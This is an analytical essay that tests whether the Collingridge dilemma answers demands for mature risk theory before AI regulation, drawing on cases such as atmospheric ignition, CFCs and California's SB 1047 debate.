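# The Collingridge dilemma as a reply to demands for mature theory before AI precaution

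## What the Collingridge dilemma is, and what mature risk theory looks like

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to change early on, before its harms are known, but slow and expensive to change by the time they are. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Birmingham, described it in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. Some critics now argue that governments should not restrict artificial intelligence (AI) to guard against catastrophic risk until scientists understand that risk as well as they understand hazards in physics or chemistry (the demand for mature theory). Others answer that by the time such a theory exists, AI will be too deeply built into economic and social life to control, so the theory will come too late to guide regulation (the Collingridge reply).

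### Collingridge's statement

Collingridge gave two reasons why technologies are difficult to control. Early on, when people can still control a technology, they do not know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018) quote the full passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that writers on responsible innovation cite it far more often than they engage with the argument behind it.

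The first half of the dilemma is the information problem, and the second half is the power problem. In the first half, Collingridge claims that too little is known early on to *warrant* control. A government may know a good deal about a young technology and still not know enough to justify controlling it. How much is enough depends on the government's standard of proof, and a stricter standard makes the information problem last longer.

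The two problems also have a common cause, since the process that reveals a technology's effects also makes it hard to change. Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that these effects appear only as firms turn the technology into products, sell it at scale and fit it into processes around which people and institutions adjust their behaviour. Collingridge called this adjustment entrenchment. Firms, users, infrastructure and other technologies come to depend on the technology, and groups form with an interest in keeping it.

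Collingridge did not think the situation hopeless, and much of the 1980 book is about ways to keep decisions correctable. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper that applies the dilemma to the timing of AI regulation, makes the same point. Parson goes further, arguing that history refutes the most extreme form of the dilemma, in which adequate control is never possible, but that the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread. The dilemma also rests on assumptions that can fail. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, identify three, about time, knowledge, and power and who holds it, and argue that changes in how science and industry work have put them in question.

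### The motor car

Collingridge based his argument on cases. Parson lists nuclear power, the major sources of air and water pollution, and the history of the automobile. *Vorstellung eines sozioinformatischen Analyseansatzes zur Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021), a German paper on technology assessment, mentions the Green Revolution, which brought modern machinery, fertiliser and high-yield crops to developing countries from the 1960s. The car's history is easy to check because members of Parliament debated the car publicly while it was new.

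Before 1896, British law in practice kept motor vehicles other than slow, heavy traction engines off the highway, as *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (2022) describes. The Locomotives on Highways Act of 1896 allowed lighter vehicles. Their numbers grew, and the Motor Car Act of 1903 required owners to register them.

The British Royal Commission on Motor Cars reported in 1906, though a story often told with the dilemma dates its report to 1908 and has it naming dust as the main problem with cars. Dust was certainly a grievance. In May 1906, according to Hansard (1906), the record of parliamentary debates, a Cheshire member raised farmers' complaints about dust from cars on country roads. John Burns, the minister responsible for local government, replied that he was still receiving resolutions about it from local bodies and was having them sent to the commission.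 It is harder to confirm that the commissioners ranked dust above everything else. *No Speed Limit for Motor Cars*, a newspaper summary of their report, puts two other matters first: abolishing the limit of twenty miles an hour, and raising taxes on cars to pay for better roads.

A parliamentary exchange from July 1908 (Hansard, 1908) is better evidence for the dilemma than the anecdote. One member asked Burns to stop registering cars that could exceed twenty miles an hour, and another proposed fifteen. Burns declined because the commission had looked into mechanical speed limits and come out against them. Then a Glasgow member, Mr Watt, asked for tarred roads to deal with the dust, "seeing that it is impossible to do away with motor cars entirely". Twelve years after Parliament had let cars onto the highway, he was proposing to rebuild the roads to suit them, which would physically entrench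 the car.

The information problem appears only partly in this case. Members rightly worried about speed, but nobody in the exchange raised exhaust pollution. Parson remarks that societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began cleaning them up.

### Precaution and the pacing problem

Precaution means acting against a possible serious harm before science has established it. The best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible harm may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This is a modest requirement because it rules out only one reason for delay, and only for serious threats and cost-effective measures.

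A stricter version puts the burden of proof on the developer. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes it, describes it as the belief that society should not accept an innovation until its developers can prove that it will cause no harm. For AI, thin evidence of a grave danger could justify making companies report serious incidents under the Rio formula. Under the strict version, a company could release nothing until it had proved its model safe, which no company could do. The philosopher Max More complains that the precautionary principle is good only for stopping technological progress. His complaint fits the strict version but largely does not apply to the Rio one.

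The pacing problem, which Larry Downes described in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), is that technology changes faster than law. Faster legislatures would solve this problem but not the Collingridge dilemma. A parliament that could act overnight would still not know early on what to forbid, and undoing what people had built would still be expensive later.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Critics who ask for mature theory can point to at least two cases in which scientists used theory to identify a possible global catastrophe before anyone had seen any harm.

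The older case began in 1942, when physicists planning the atomic bomb met at Berkeley. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the energy released would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. It also reports that J. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, and that the two concluded it called for further experiments.

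The calculation people now cite is in a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They treated the question as one of energy balance. A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it by radiation.

For the gain, they took the most dangerous reaction they could find, in which two nitrogen-14 nuclei turn into magnesium-24 and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The power produced per nitrogen nucleus is

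P = ½ N ⟨σv⟩ Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, Q is the 17.7 MeV, v is the relative speed of two nuclei, and σ is the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets stand for an average over the speeds found at a given temperature. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no measured value for σ, so they put in the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, as if every collision led to fusion. They also ran a less extreme version, in which slow nuclei mostly fail to get through the electrical repulsion between them.

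The burning region loses energy because hot nuclei heat the electrons around them, which emit X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, a process called bremsstrahlung. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. For each temperature of the nuclei, the three physicists calculated how hot the electrons would become and how fast they would radiate.

They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. A fire could spread only if the factor fell below 1. It was very large at lower temperatures and shrank as the temperature rose, reaching its lowest value, about 1.6, just beyond 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

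There was a second barrier besides this seemingly narrow margin. To keep a reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, large enough to catch the alpha particles before they escaped. Such a ball holds about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and heating the nuclei alone to 10 MeV takes about 6 × 10³² MeV. The complete fission of a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so the bomb would have to fission more than a million kilograms even if all its energy heated the air. By the report's estimate, at most one per cent would. Trinity, the first test bomb, fissioned roughly one kilogram. A larger ball of air would also lose energy as hot electrons transferred it to passing light (inverse Compton scattering).

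Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made it a policy to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure, and they still judged it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they allowed for a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

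The report is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, mistakenly has the physicists writing its inconclusive last sentence before going ahead with the test. He compares that sentence with the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet replicate itself autonomously and called for further research. The wording is similar, but the 1946 text cannot show what the people in charge knew in July 1945. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier, unpublished report in 1943, and its reasoning may have been similar. Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the conclusions before Trinity had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". This remark is weak evidence, because Teller was defending the hydrogen bomb at the time and had a reason to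 make the earlier risk look larger, but it does not suggest that the theory was complete when the decision had to be made.

Before the underwater test of 1946, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote that the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked exceedingly weak to an outsider. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing cross sections. Wiescher and Langanke report that Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, did not learn directly why anyone wanted the data. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at Livermore concluded that no explosion could set off a spreading nuclear detonation in the Earth's air or oceans. They found that an ocean with twenty times its actual share of heavy hydrogen would burn,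 but only if a bomb of 20 million megatons ignited it.

### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Theory gave the all-clear on the atmosphere. On the ozone layer it gave a warning, and governments acted on it.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that react with almost nothing. Manufacturers valued them for this and sold them from the 1930s, first as refrigerants and later as spray-can propellants. By the early 1970s James Lovelock had found them in air far from any factory. In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* on where the molecules end up.

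1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs. They do not dissolve in rain, they do not react with other gases, and the sunlight that reaches the ground is too weak in short wavelengths to break them. They last for decades (Molina and Rowland put it at 40 to 150 years) and drift upwards.
2. Above about 20 kilometres they meet harder ultraviolet light, which splits off a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
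4. The chlorine monoxide then meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

Adding the last two steps gives O₃ + O → 2 O₂. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, because the steps destroy ozone but leave the chlorine atom free to react again. A single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound such as hydrogen chloride, which is how a trace gas could affect the whole planet. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Molina and Rowland expected CFC concentrations to reach 10 to 30 times their 1974 level if emissions continued.

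Other scientists could test parts of this quickly. Balloon flights in 1975 found that CFCs thin out with height in the stratosphere, as expected if ultraviolet light breaks them up, and in 1976 an instrument detected chlorine monoxide there. Oregon passed the first ban on CFC spray cans in 1975. The US federal government banned most of them in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps over the next few years.

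At that point nobody had measured a loss of ozone that they could attribute to CFCs. Over the following decade, as chemists remeasured reaction rates, official American estimates of the eventual loss moved between a few per cent and nearly twenty. So the first bans were based on a mechanism that scientists were confident in, even though they were very unsure how much ozone would be lost.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, of the British Antarctic Survey, reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had dropped by about a third since the 1960s. Theory had correctly identified chlorine as the cause of ozone loss but had not predicted this drop. The 1974 cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the dark, cold lower stratosphere near the pole, and the models had predicted a slow, worldwide thinning at greater heights. Researchers later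 found that chlorine leaves its stable compounds on the surfaces of ice and acid clouds, then destroys ozone through a different catalytic cycle.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks had relied on the global models and left the Antarctic ozone hole aside because its cause was still in dispute. Research flights tied the hole to chlorine, but those results came out only after the signing. In 1990 governments turned the cut into a full phase-out. Because CFCs last so long, the United Nations' scientific assessment of 2022 did not expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

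The ozone case partly supports the critics, because Molina and Rowland used a good theory to warn of ozone damage eleven years before anyone found the hole. The timing supports them less, since CFCs had by then been on the market for some forty years and were already entrenched. Governments then started to act well before the theory had reached the standard that people now credit it with.

### What made these theories mature

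In both cases scientists reasoned about conditions that nobody had observed, using laws that they had good reason to trust there. No laboratory had held air at 100 billion degrees, but nuclei still repel each other electrically at that temperature, energy is still conserved, and accelerated electrons still radiate. The US Army's official history of the Manhattan Project described the electrical forces of the nucleus as among the best understood phenomena in physics. In a 1946 article, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe compared an underwater bomb with the sun. Even if the bomb reached the temperature of the sun's centre, he reasoned, it would do so only in a very small volume, and radiation would carry the heat off at once. Molina and Rowland likewise inferred a new danger from ordinary reactions that chemists could run in a laboratory.

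The theories also dealt with quantities that people could measure or at least bound, which mattered more than complete knowledge. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know the cross section, the most important number in their problem, but they could set an upper limit on it from the size of a nucleus and show that the air would not burn even at that limit. The ozone chemists could not bound the final ozone loss as tightly, but they had figures for the tonnage of CFCs sold, the rate constants and the absorption of ultraviolet light, and they could say which of these they needed to know better.

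The predictions could also have proved the theories wrong without anyone having to wait for the catastrophe. If experiments at the Oak Ridge accelerator had shown nitrogen nuclei fusing far more readily than their size allowed, the safety factor would have disappeared. If the balloon measurements had shown as much CFC at 30 kilometres as at 15, step two of the ozone argument would have been wrong.

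Parson gives a reason why such theories are available for some technologies and not others. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way, through flows of material or energy that science already understands. Parson says most of the successes in environmental and safety regulation over the past forty years involved technologies of this kind. The harder cases involve a newly identified mechanism of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people and governments respond, or a capability so broad that nobody can say exactly what it covers. Häggström, who believes the danger from AI is already well into double-digit percentages, accepts that nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that releasing a new model will end in catastrophe.

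## Stating the demand for mature theory and the Collingridge reply exactly

People who want AI policy to wait for better science differ on what it should wait for. According to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which published a conversation with him, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they fully understand it. Full understanding could require a tested theory of how AI would cause a catastrophe, a justified probability that it will, harm that has already happened, or proof that AI adds to dangers people already face.

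A government can have one of these without the others. The first bans on CFC spray cans, for example, would have passed a test that required a mechanism but failed one that required observed harm.

### A tested theory of the mechanism

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen (2023), a co-founder of a16z, called the fear that AI will kill everyone non-scientific and asked the people who hold it, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. He wrote that the main answer he hears is that he cannot prove a catastrophe won't happen.

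These are fair questions. The physicists who worked out whether a bomb could ignite the air had good answers to all of them. Nobody can answer them as well for an AI system that escapes human control. Narrower dangers are easier to test. For example, experiments can test whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because testing could not rule out such help.

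Andreessen does not hold his own view to the same standard. He says that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that people own and control it, but he names no observation that would change his mind.

His firm has since campaigned against regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that the firm had backed a super PAC, a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums, whose leaders want to counter efforts to slow AI down. The firm had earlier supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That support is hard to reconcile with a demand for theory, because the moratorium would have blocked state laws for a decade even if a tested theory had arrived in its second year. In *Beyond P(doom)*, a June 2026 conversation, Andreessen named regulation among the main barriers holding AI back (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026).

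### Justified probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a government may not restrict people's freedom based on a probability that nobody can justify to them. They consider how a forecaster might justify one.

An inductive estimate relies on similar past cases, as when an insurer predicts a driver's accidents from those of other drivers in the same city. Human extinction through AI has no similar past cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither helps anyone judge how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent system.

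A deductive estimate relies on a trusted model. Asteroids are the exception among existential risks because they have one. Researchers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones that nobody has seen, and can calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The unknowns for AI are technical progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

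That leaves subjective judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) spent months trying to persuade one another. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

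Track records cannot show who is right, because the usual scoring rules barely penalise forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower.

1. If true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the two forecasters differ on only a share ε of events.
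2. On those events the better forecaster gains about ε on average under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Her average lead over all events is therefore about ε², or one part in ten thousand.
3. Luck hides a lead that small until each has made roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts, which is a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the lead is about ε³ and the number rises to 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

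The totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. Hardly anyone makes that many, so the practical point still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do some good even if the existential risk were negligible. They are not simply telling governments to wait, since they concede that concrete evidence of the risk may come too late and do not expect reliable probabilities to arrive. They also assert that restricting development would probably increase the risk. This claim is less careful than the rest of the essay, because if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know whether a restriction would raise or lower it. They have since made a fuller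 case in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), where they expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did.

### Observed harm and the veto of SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In their *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill as the bare minimum and noted that it had no licensing regime.

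Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, came closest to demanding observed harm. In a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety" such as discrimination and misinformation, but thought the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks. She wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or producing weapons. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to do the things the bill covered, such as shutting down an electric grid.

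A government that acts only on observed harm cannot prevent the first catastrophe. But Lofgren also had an objection that does not depend on harm having happened. The bill would have tied developers' legal duties to standard safety tests and official guidance that did not yet exist, and she doubted that rules based on such young science would protect anyone. She did not want every new rule to wait, since she supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its public computing programme for research. After the veto she said, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), that any framework for AI risk should be based on empirical data and that the matter belonged to the federal government.

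Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power and ignored where people used them. He argued that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large model doing routine work would face strict rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) groups him with Lofgren as someone who objected to acting on risks that nobody had observed, but his own words do not fit that description.

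Newsom wanted regulation to draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities, apparently meaning evidence of where AI is heading, but he did not explain how much evidence would be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's insistence on safety protocols, because the bill's main effect would have been to make developers of models costing over $100 million write, publish and follow such protocols. Newsom could reply that he wanted protocols for different models, but that objection is more about which models the bill covered than about missing evidence.

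Newsom announced at the time that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and others would help develop the analysis, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a successor, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, and it still determines which models it covers by the computing power used to train them. No AI catastrophe had happened in between, so a legislature could evidently meet Newsom's demand before one occurred.

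### Marginal risk

In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Martin Casado (2024), a partner at a16z, argues that lawmakers should go beyond existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He defines marginal risk as a new class of risk that a new technology introduces and that requires a fundamental change of policy, and his example is early internet worms.

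This test is stricter than it sounds, because researchers more often use "marginal risk" for any danger that AI adds to what people could already do without it. If AI doubled the number of successful cyberattacks, the marginal risk in that sense would be large. Under Casado's definition there might be none, because cyberattacks are not a new class of threat.

The comparison is sensible, since without one a legislature could blame AI for dangers that would exist anyway. But Casado's evidence concerned models that were already in use. In December 2024, he recalled that people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and wrote that far more powerful models had since had minimal effects on the threat landscape. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations.

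Fortune (2024) quoted Casado admitting that, as a venture capitalist, he "clearly" has a bias. He hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future. His position had changed little by January 2026, when Perault, Ramaswamy and Casado (2026) argued for evidence-based policy that does not single out a technology, in a conversation titled *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*. In its notes to the conversation, a16z again asked that any new law clearly define marginal risks.

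Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who appeared with Casado at the Fortune event, co-wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) with sixteen others, including Li, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who led the paper. They too call for research on marginal risk, but they ask for less than Casado does. In the passage that Casper and colleagues quote, the paper reserves the "high evidentiary standard" for "highly committal policy". A ban on training large models would surely count as highly committal, but a duty to register them might not. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and many of the same co-authors added that policy should itself speed up the production of evidence.

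### The Collingridge reply, premise by premise

The Collingridge reply has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The knowledge that the demand requires will come only once AI is in wide use (the knowledge premise).
2. Wide use entrenches AI (the entrenchment premise).
3. Nobody can bring entrenched AI under control in time to prevent the harm (the control premise).
4. The possible harm is grave enough to matter (the gravity premise).
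5. So nobody can meet the demand while meeting it would still help.

The conclusion is about timing and follows without the gravity premise. Gravity matters for a further step, easily left unstated, that governments should therefore act before anyone has met the demand. If the possible harm were trivial, the demand would still be impossible to meet in time, but nobody would have much reason to care.

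The control premise is stronger than Collingridge's own statement, in which late control is expensive and slow but not impossible. Slow control may still come too late if the harm follows soon after the evidence, but a defender of the reply has to argue separately that AI could do damage that quickly.

Whether the knowledge premise is true depends on which demand someone is making.

| Demand | What would meet it | Would it have to wait for wide use? |
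|---|---|---|
| Tested mechanism | A theory whose predictions experiments could refute | Not always. Physicists and chemists tested theirs with accelerators and balloons |
| Justified probability | Similar past cases, or a trusted model | Wide use might not supply it either |
| Observed harm | Documented damage from AI | Mostly, though accidents in testing can come earlier |
| Marginal risk | A comparison with what people can do without AI | Partly. Trials can compare the two before release, but not for every effect |

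The Collingridge reply works best against a demand for observed harm. It works poorly against a demand for probabilities, because a billion people could use AI for ten years without producing a record of past extinctions from which to estimate the risk. Waiting for that estimate is futile whether or not AI becomes entrenched, and Narayanan and Kapoor more or less agree. They favor policies that do not need the estimate, so anyone who uses Collingridge against them has to show that those policies would not be enough.

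### What "self-defeating" can mean

Someone who calls the demand self-defeating may mean that nobody can ever meet it in time. This claim requires the strongest form of the control premise, that control is impossible by the time the harms are clear. That premise is true when the first clear evidence would be the catastrophe itself, as with human extinction. It is much less plausible for harms that begin small and grow, because the early cases give a warning.

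A milder claim is that the knowledge arrives late and is then harder to act on. Collingridge's own wording is enough to support this claim. Governments still managed to phase out CFCs after decades of use, though the ozone layer is recovering slowly, so "self-defeating" is too strong a word for that case. Waiting did harm, and whether it was justified depends on how burdensome earlier action would have been.

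Casper and colleagues argue that too high a standard of evidence can make evidence harder to gather, because some rules exist mainly to produce it. If a government waits for proof of risks before requiring developers to document and report them, it gives up one of its best ways of learning about those risks. This argument does not depend on entrenchment, so it would hold even if AI were easy to change later.

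It applies only to critics who would delay evidence-seeking measures along with everything else. Taken literally, Casado's wording would delay them, since a new reporting duty departs from the existing rules. Bommasani and his co-authors avoid the problem by applying their high standard only to highly committal policy. Lofgren partly avoids it, because she wanted to protect whistleblowers, who are a source of evidence.

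### Why the dilemma alone favours neither side

Critics of regulation can also cite Collingridge, because the information problem gives a reason not to act. Lofgren's argument about SB 1047 is very close to the information problem. Someone who cites only the power problem, which gives a reason not to wait, leaves out half of the dilemma.

Rules can become entrenched too. Companies build their procedures around a regulation, officials build careers on enforcing it, and firms that can afford to comply may want to keep it because it protects them from smaller rivals. A bad early rule can therefore be hard to remove for much the same reasons as a bad technology.

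Bengio and colleagues include this danger in what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, presented the same choice and added that waiting could make some risks impossible to mitigate.

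The evidence dilemma, as stated in the 2026 edition, differs from Collingridge's in that the drawback of waiting is exposure to harm and only the regulation becomes entrenched. That wording therefore does not support the power problem. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so neither side can claim its support. More than a hundred experts contributed, and its advisory panel included nominees from over thirty countries and international organisations. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor belonged to the writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. They disagree about how much evidence a government should require, so their participation does not show that they agree on what to do about the dilemma.

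The evidence is also much thinner for some AI risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity weaknesses. For dangers that future capabilities might bring, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A legislature can therefore face the dilemma over loss of control but hardly at all over fraud.

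### What the reply needs in addition

Without the gravity premise, the reply is too broad, because it would justify restricting every new technology. Electric lighting, radio and the internet all had effects that people understood only after wide use, and all became hard to remove. The reply would therefore have justified holding back electric lighting until there was a theory of its social consequences. Andreessen lists all three technologies as past objects of moral panic.

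Requiring the harm to be grave does not fully solve this, since anyone can imagine a grave harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments do not worry much about an alien invasion, although it too could end humanity. They compare some arguments about extinction with Pascal's wager, in which avoiding an infinite loss takes priority however small its probability. So the harm must also be credible, meaning that there is some specific reason to expect it.

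The knowledge premise is that people cannot learn what they need before wide use, but the gravity premise requires them to know something important about the danger already. The two are compatible only if it takes less evidence to show that a danger is credible than to meet the demand for mature theory. The ozone case shows that this is possible, since the mechanism was credible long before anyone could say how much ozone would be lost.

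People often offer expert opinion as a reason to take AI risk seriously. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Most of them were academics without ties to AI companies, which weakens the suspicion that the fear is a sales pitch. Narayanan and Kapoor would tell policymakers to ignore such figures, because a survey average doesn't explain why anyone believes it. They are right that it cannot replace an account of how AI would cause the harm. The survey does distinguish AI from alien invasion, which few of the relevant experts worry about, but a defender of the Collingridge reply would do better to point to what AI systems do in tests and in use.

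Requiring the danger to be credible answers the objection that the reply proves too much. To answer the objection that the dilemma counts against early action as well as for it, the defender needs the premise that acting early and being wrong would do less damage, or be easier to undo, than waiting and being wrong. There must also be a measure that would reduce the harm even if the theory behind it is partly mistaken. Otherwise early action has drawbacks and no benefit, however grave the danger.

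With these additions, the reply supports a narrower conclusion than "regulate AI now". It argues that a government should not make a particular measure wait for mature theory, and the case has to be made separately for each measure. The argument could succeed for a duty to report serious incidents, because the duty is cheap and a legislature can repeal it. A long ban on training larger models would need far more evidence, since a mistaken ban could forfeit large benefits. Bommasani and his co-authors could accept that reasoning without giving up anything they wrote in 2024, but Casado could not, because his rule makes even the reporting duty wait until someone has established the marginal risk.

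## Finding out what can be known about AI's risks before wide use

The Collingridge reply starts from the claim that people will learn what they need to know about AI's dangers only once AI is in wide use. Some technologies follow this pattern and others don't, depending largely on how they cause harm. The legal scholar Edward Parson has compared past cases on this point.

### Six kinds of technological risk

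In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviewed about forty years of experience with environmental and safety risks. For each kind of risk he asked how well people understood it and whether they had the technical skill, legal authority and political support to act. Societies managed three kinds fairly well and struggled with three others.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Knowledge | Control | Record |
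|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar mechanism of harm | Emissions from new industrial processes | Good | Contested, but catches up | Good |
| Systems with precaution built in | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Limited | Strong | Good |
| Dangers from research itself | Recombinant DNA, altered flu viruses, particle colliders | Very weak | Very strong | Good, or lucky |
| Newly identified mechanism of harm | Smog, persistent pesticides, acid rain | Disputed at first | Weak, because the product is already in use | Slow |
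| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, genetic enhancement | Weak until people adapt | Hard to aim | Poor |
| Weakly defined technologies | Synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI | Weak, because one name covers so much | Easy to misdirect or evade | Poor |

Parson writes that when a new technology does harm in a familiar way, opponents of regulation often win the first one or two disputes but lose later, as the activity grows and engineers make the remedies cheaper. He counts this as success only where nature can withstand the harm without sudden collapse until adequate rules are in place.

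Nuclear power is the most awkward case for the demand for mature theory. Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma more strongly than any other technology. Serious accidents are rare and the plants are complicated, so nobody could reliably calculate the chance of a disaster. Parson nevertheless judges the safety record a remarkable success. He puts projected public deaths from radiation at about zero for both Three Mile Island and Fukushima, although the evacuation around Fukushima killed roughly fifty ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and he uses an estimate of some 4,000 later cancer deaths. For comparison, he cites an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

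Nuclear operators compensated for what they did not know by adding layers of protection, so that a single failure would not spread. The plants were few, competent organisations ran them, and almost nobody opposed strict safety in principle. Parson accepts that this may be more precaution than a perfectly informed society would choose. He also admits that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of a rare disaster, and that the problems of waste and weapons material remain. Still, societies imposed strict controls on nuclear plants without waiting for a theory that could predict accidents.

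Scientists knew even less when they asked whether their own experiments might cause a catastrophe. They asked this about recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and later about plans to make flu viruses more transmissible and about colliders that might conceivably have destroyed the Earth. Experts disagreed about whether these dangers deserved attention at all, but public funders and small networks of scientists could easily delay the work during the debate. Parson isn't sure this counts as good management, because the assessments may have been more ritual than reasoning and humanity may simply have been lucky.

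The badly managed risks include almost all the hardest environmental disputes of the past half century. In most of them, as with CFCs, scientists discovered that a product already on sale did harm in a way no one had suspected. Honest scientific doubt then mixed with the arguments of firms that stood to lose. Parson expects a new mechanism of harm to be a better predictor of trouble than a new technology.

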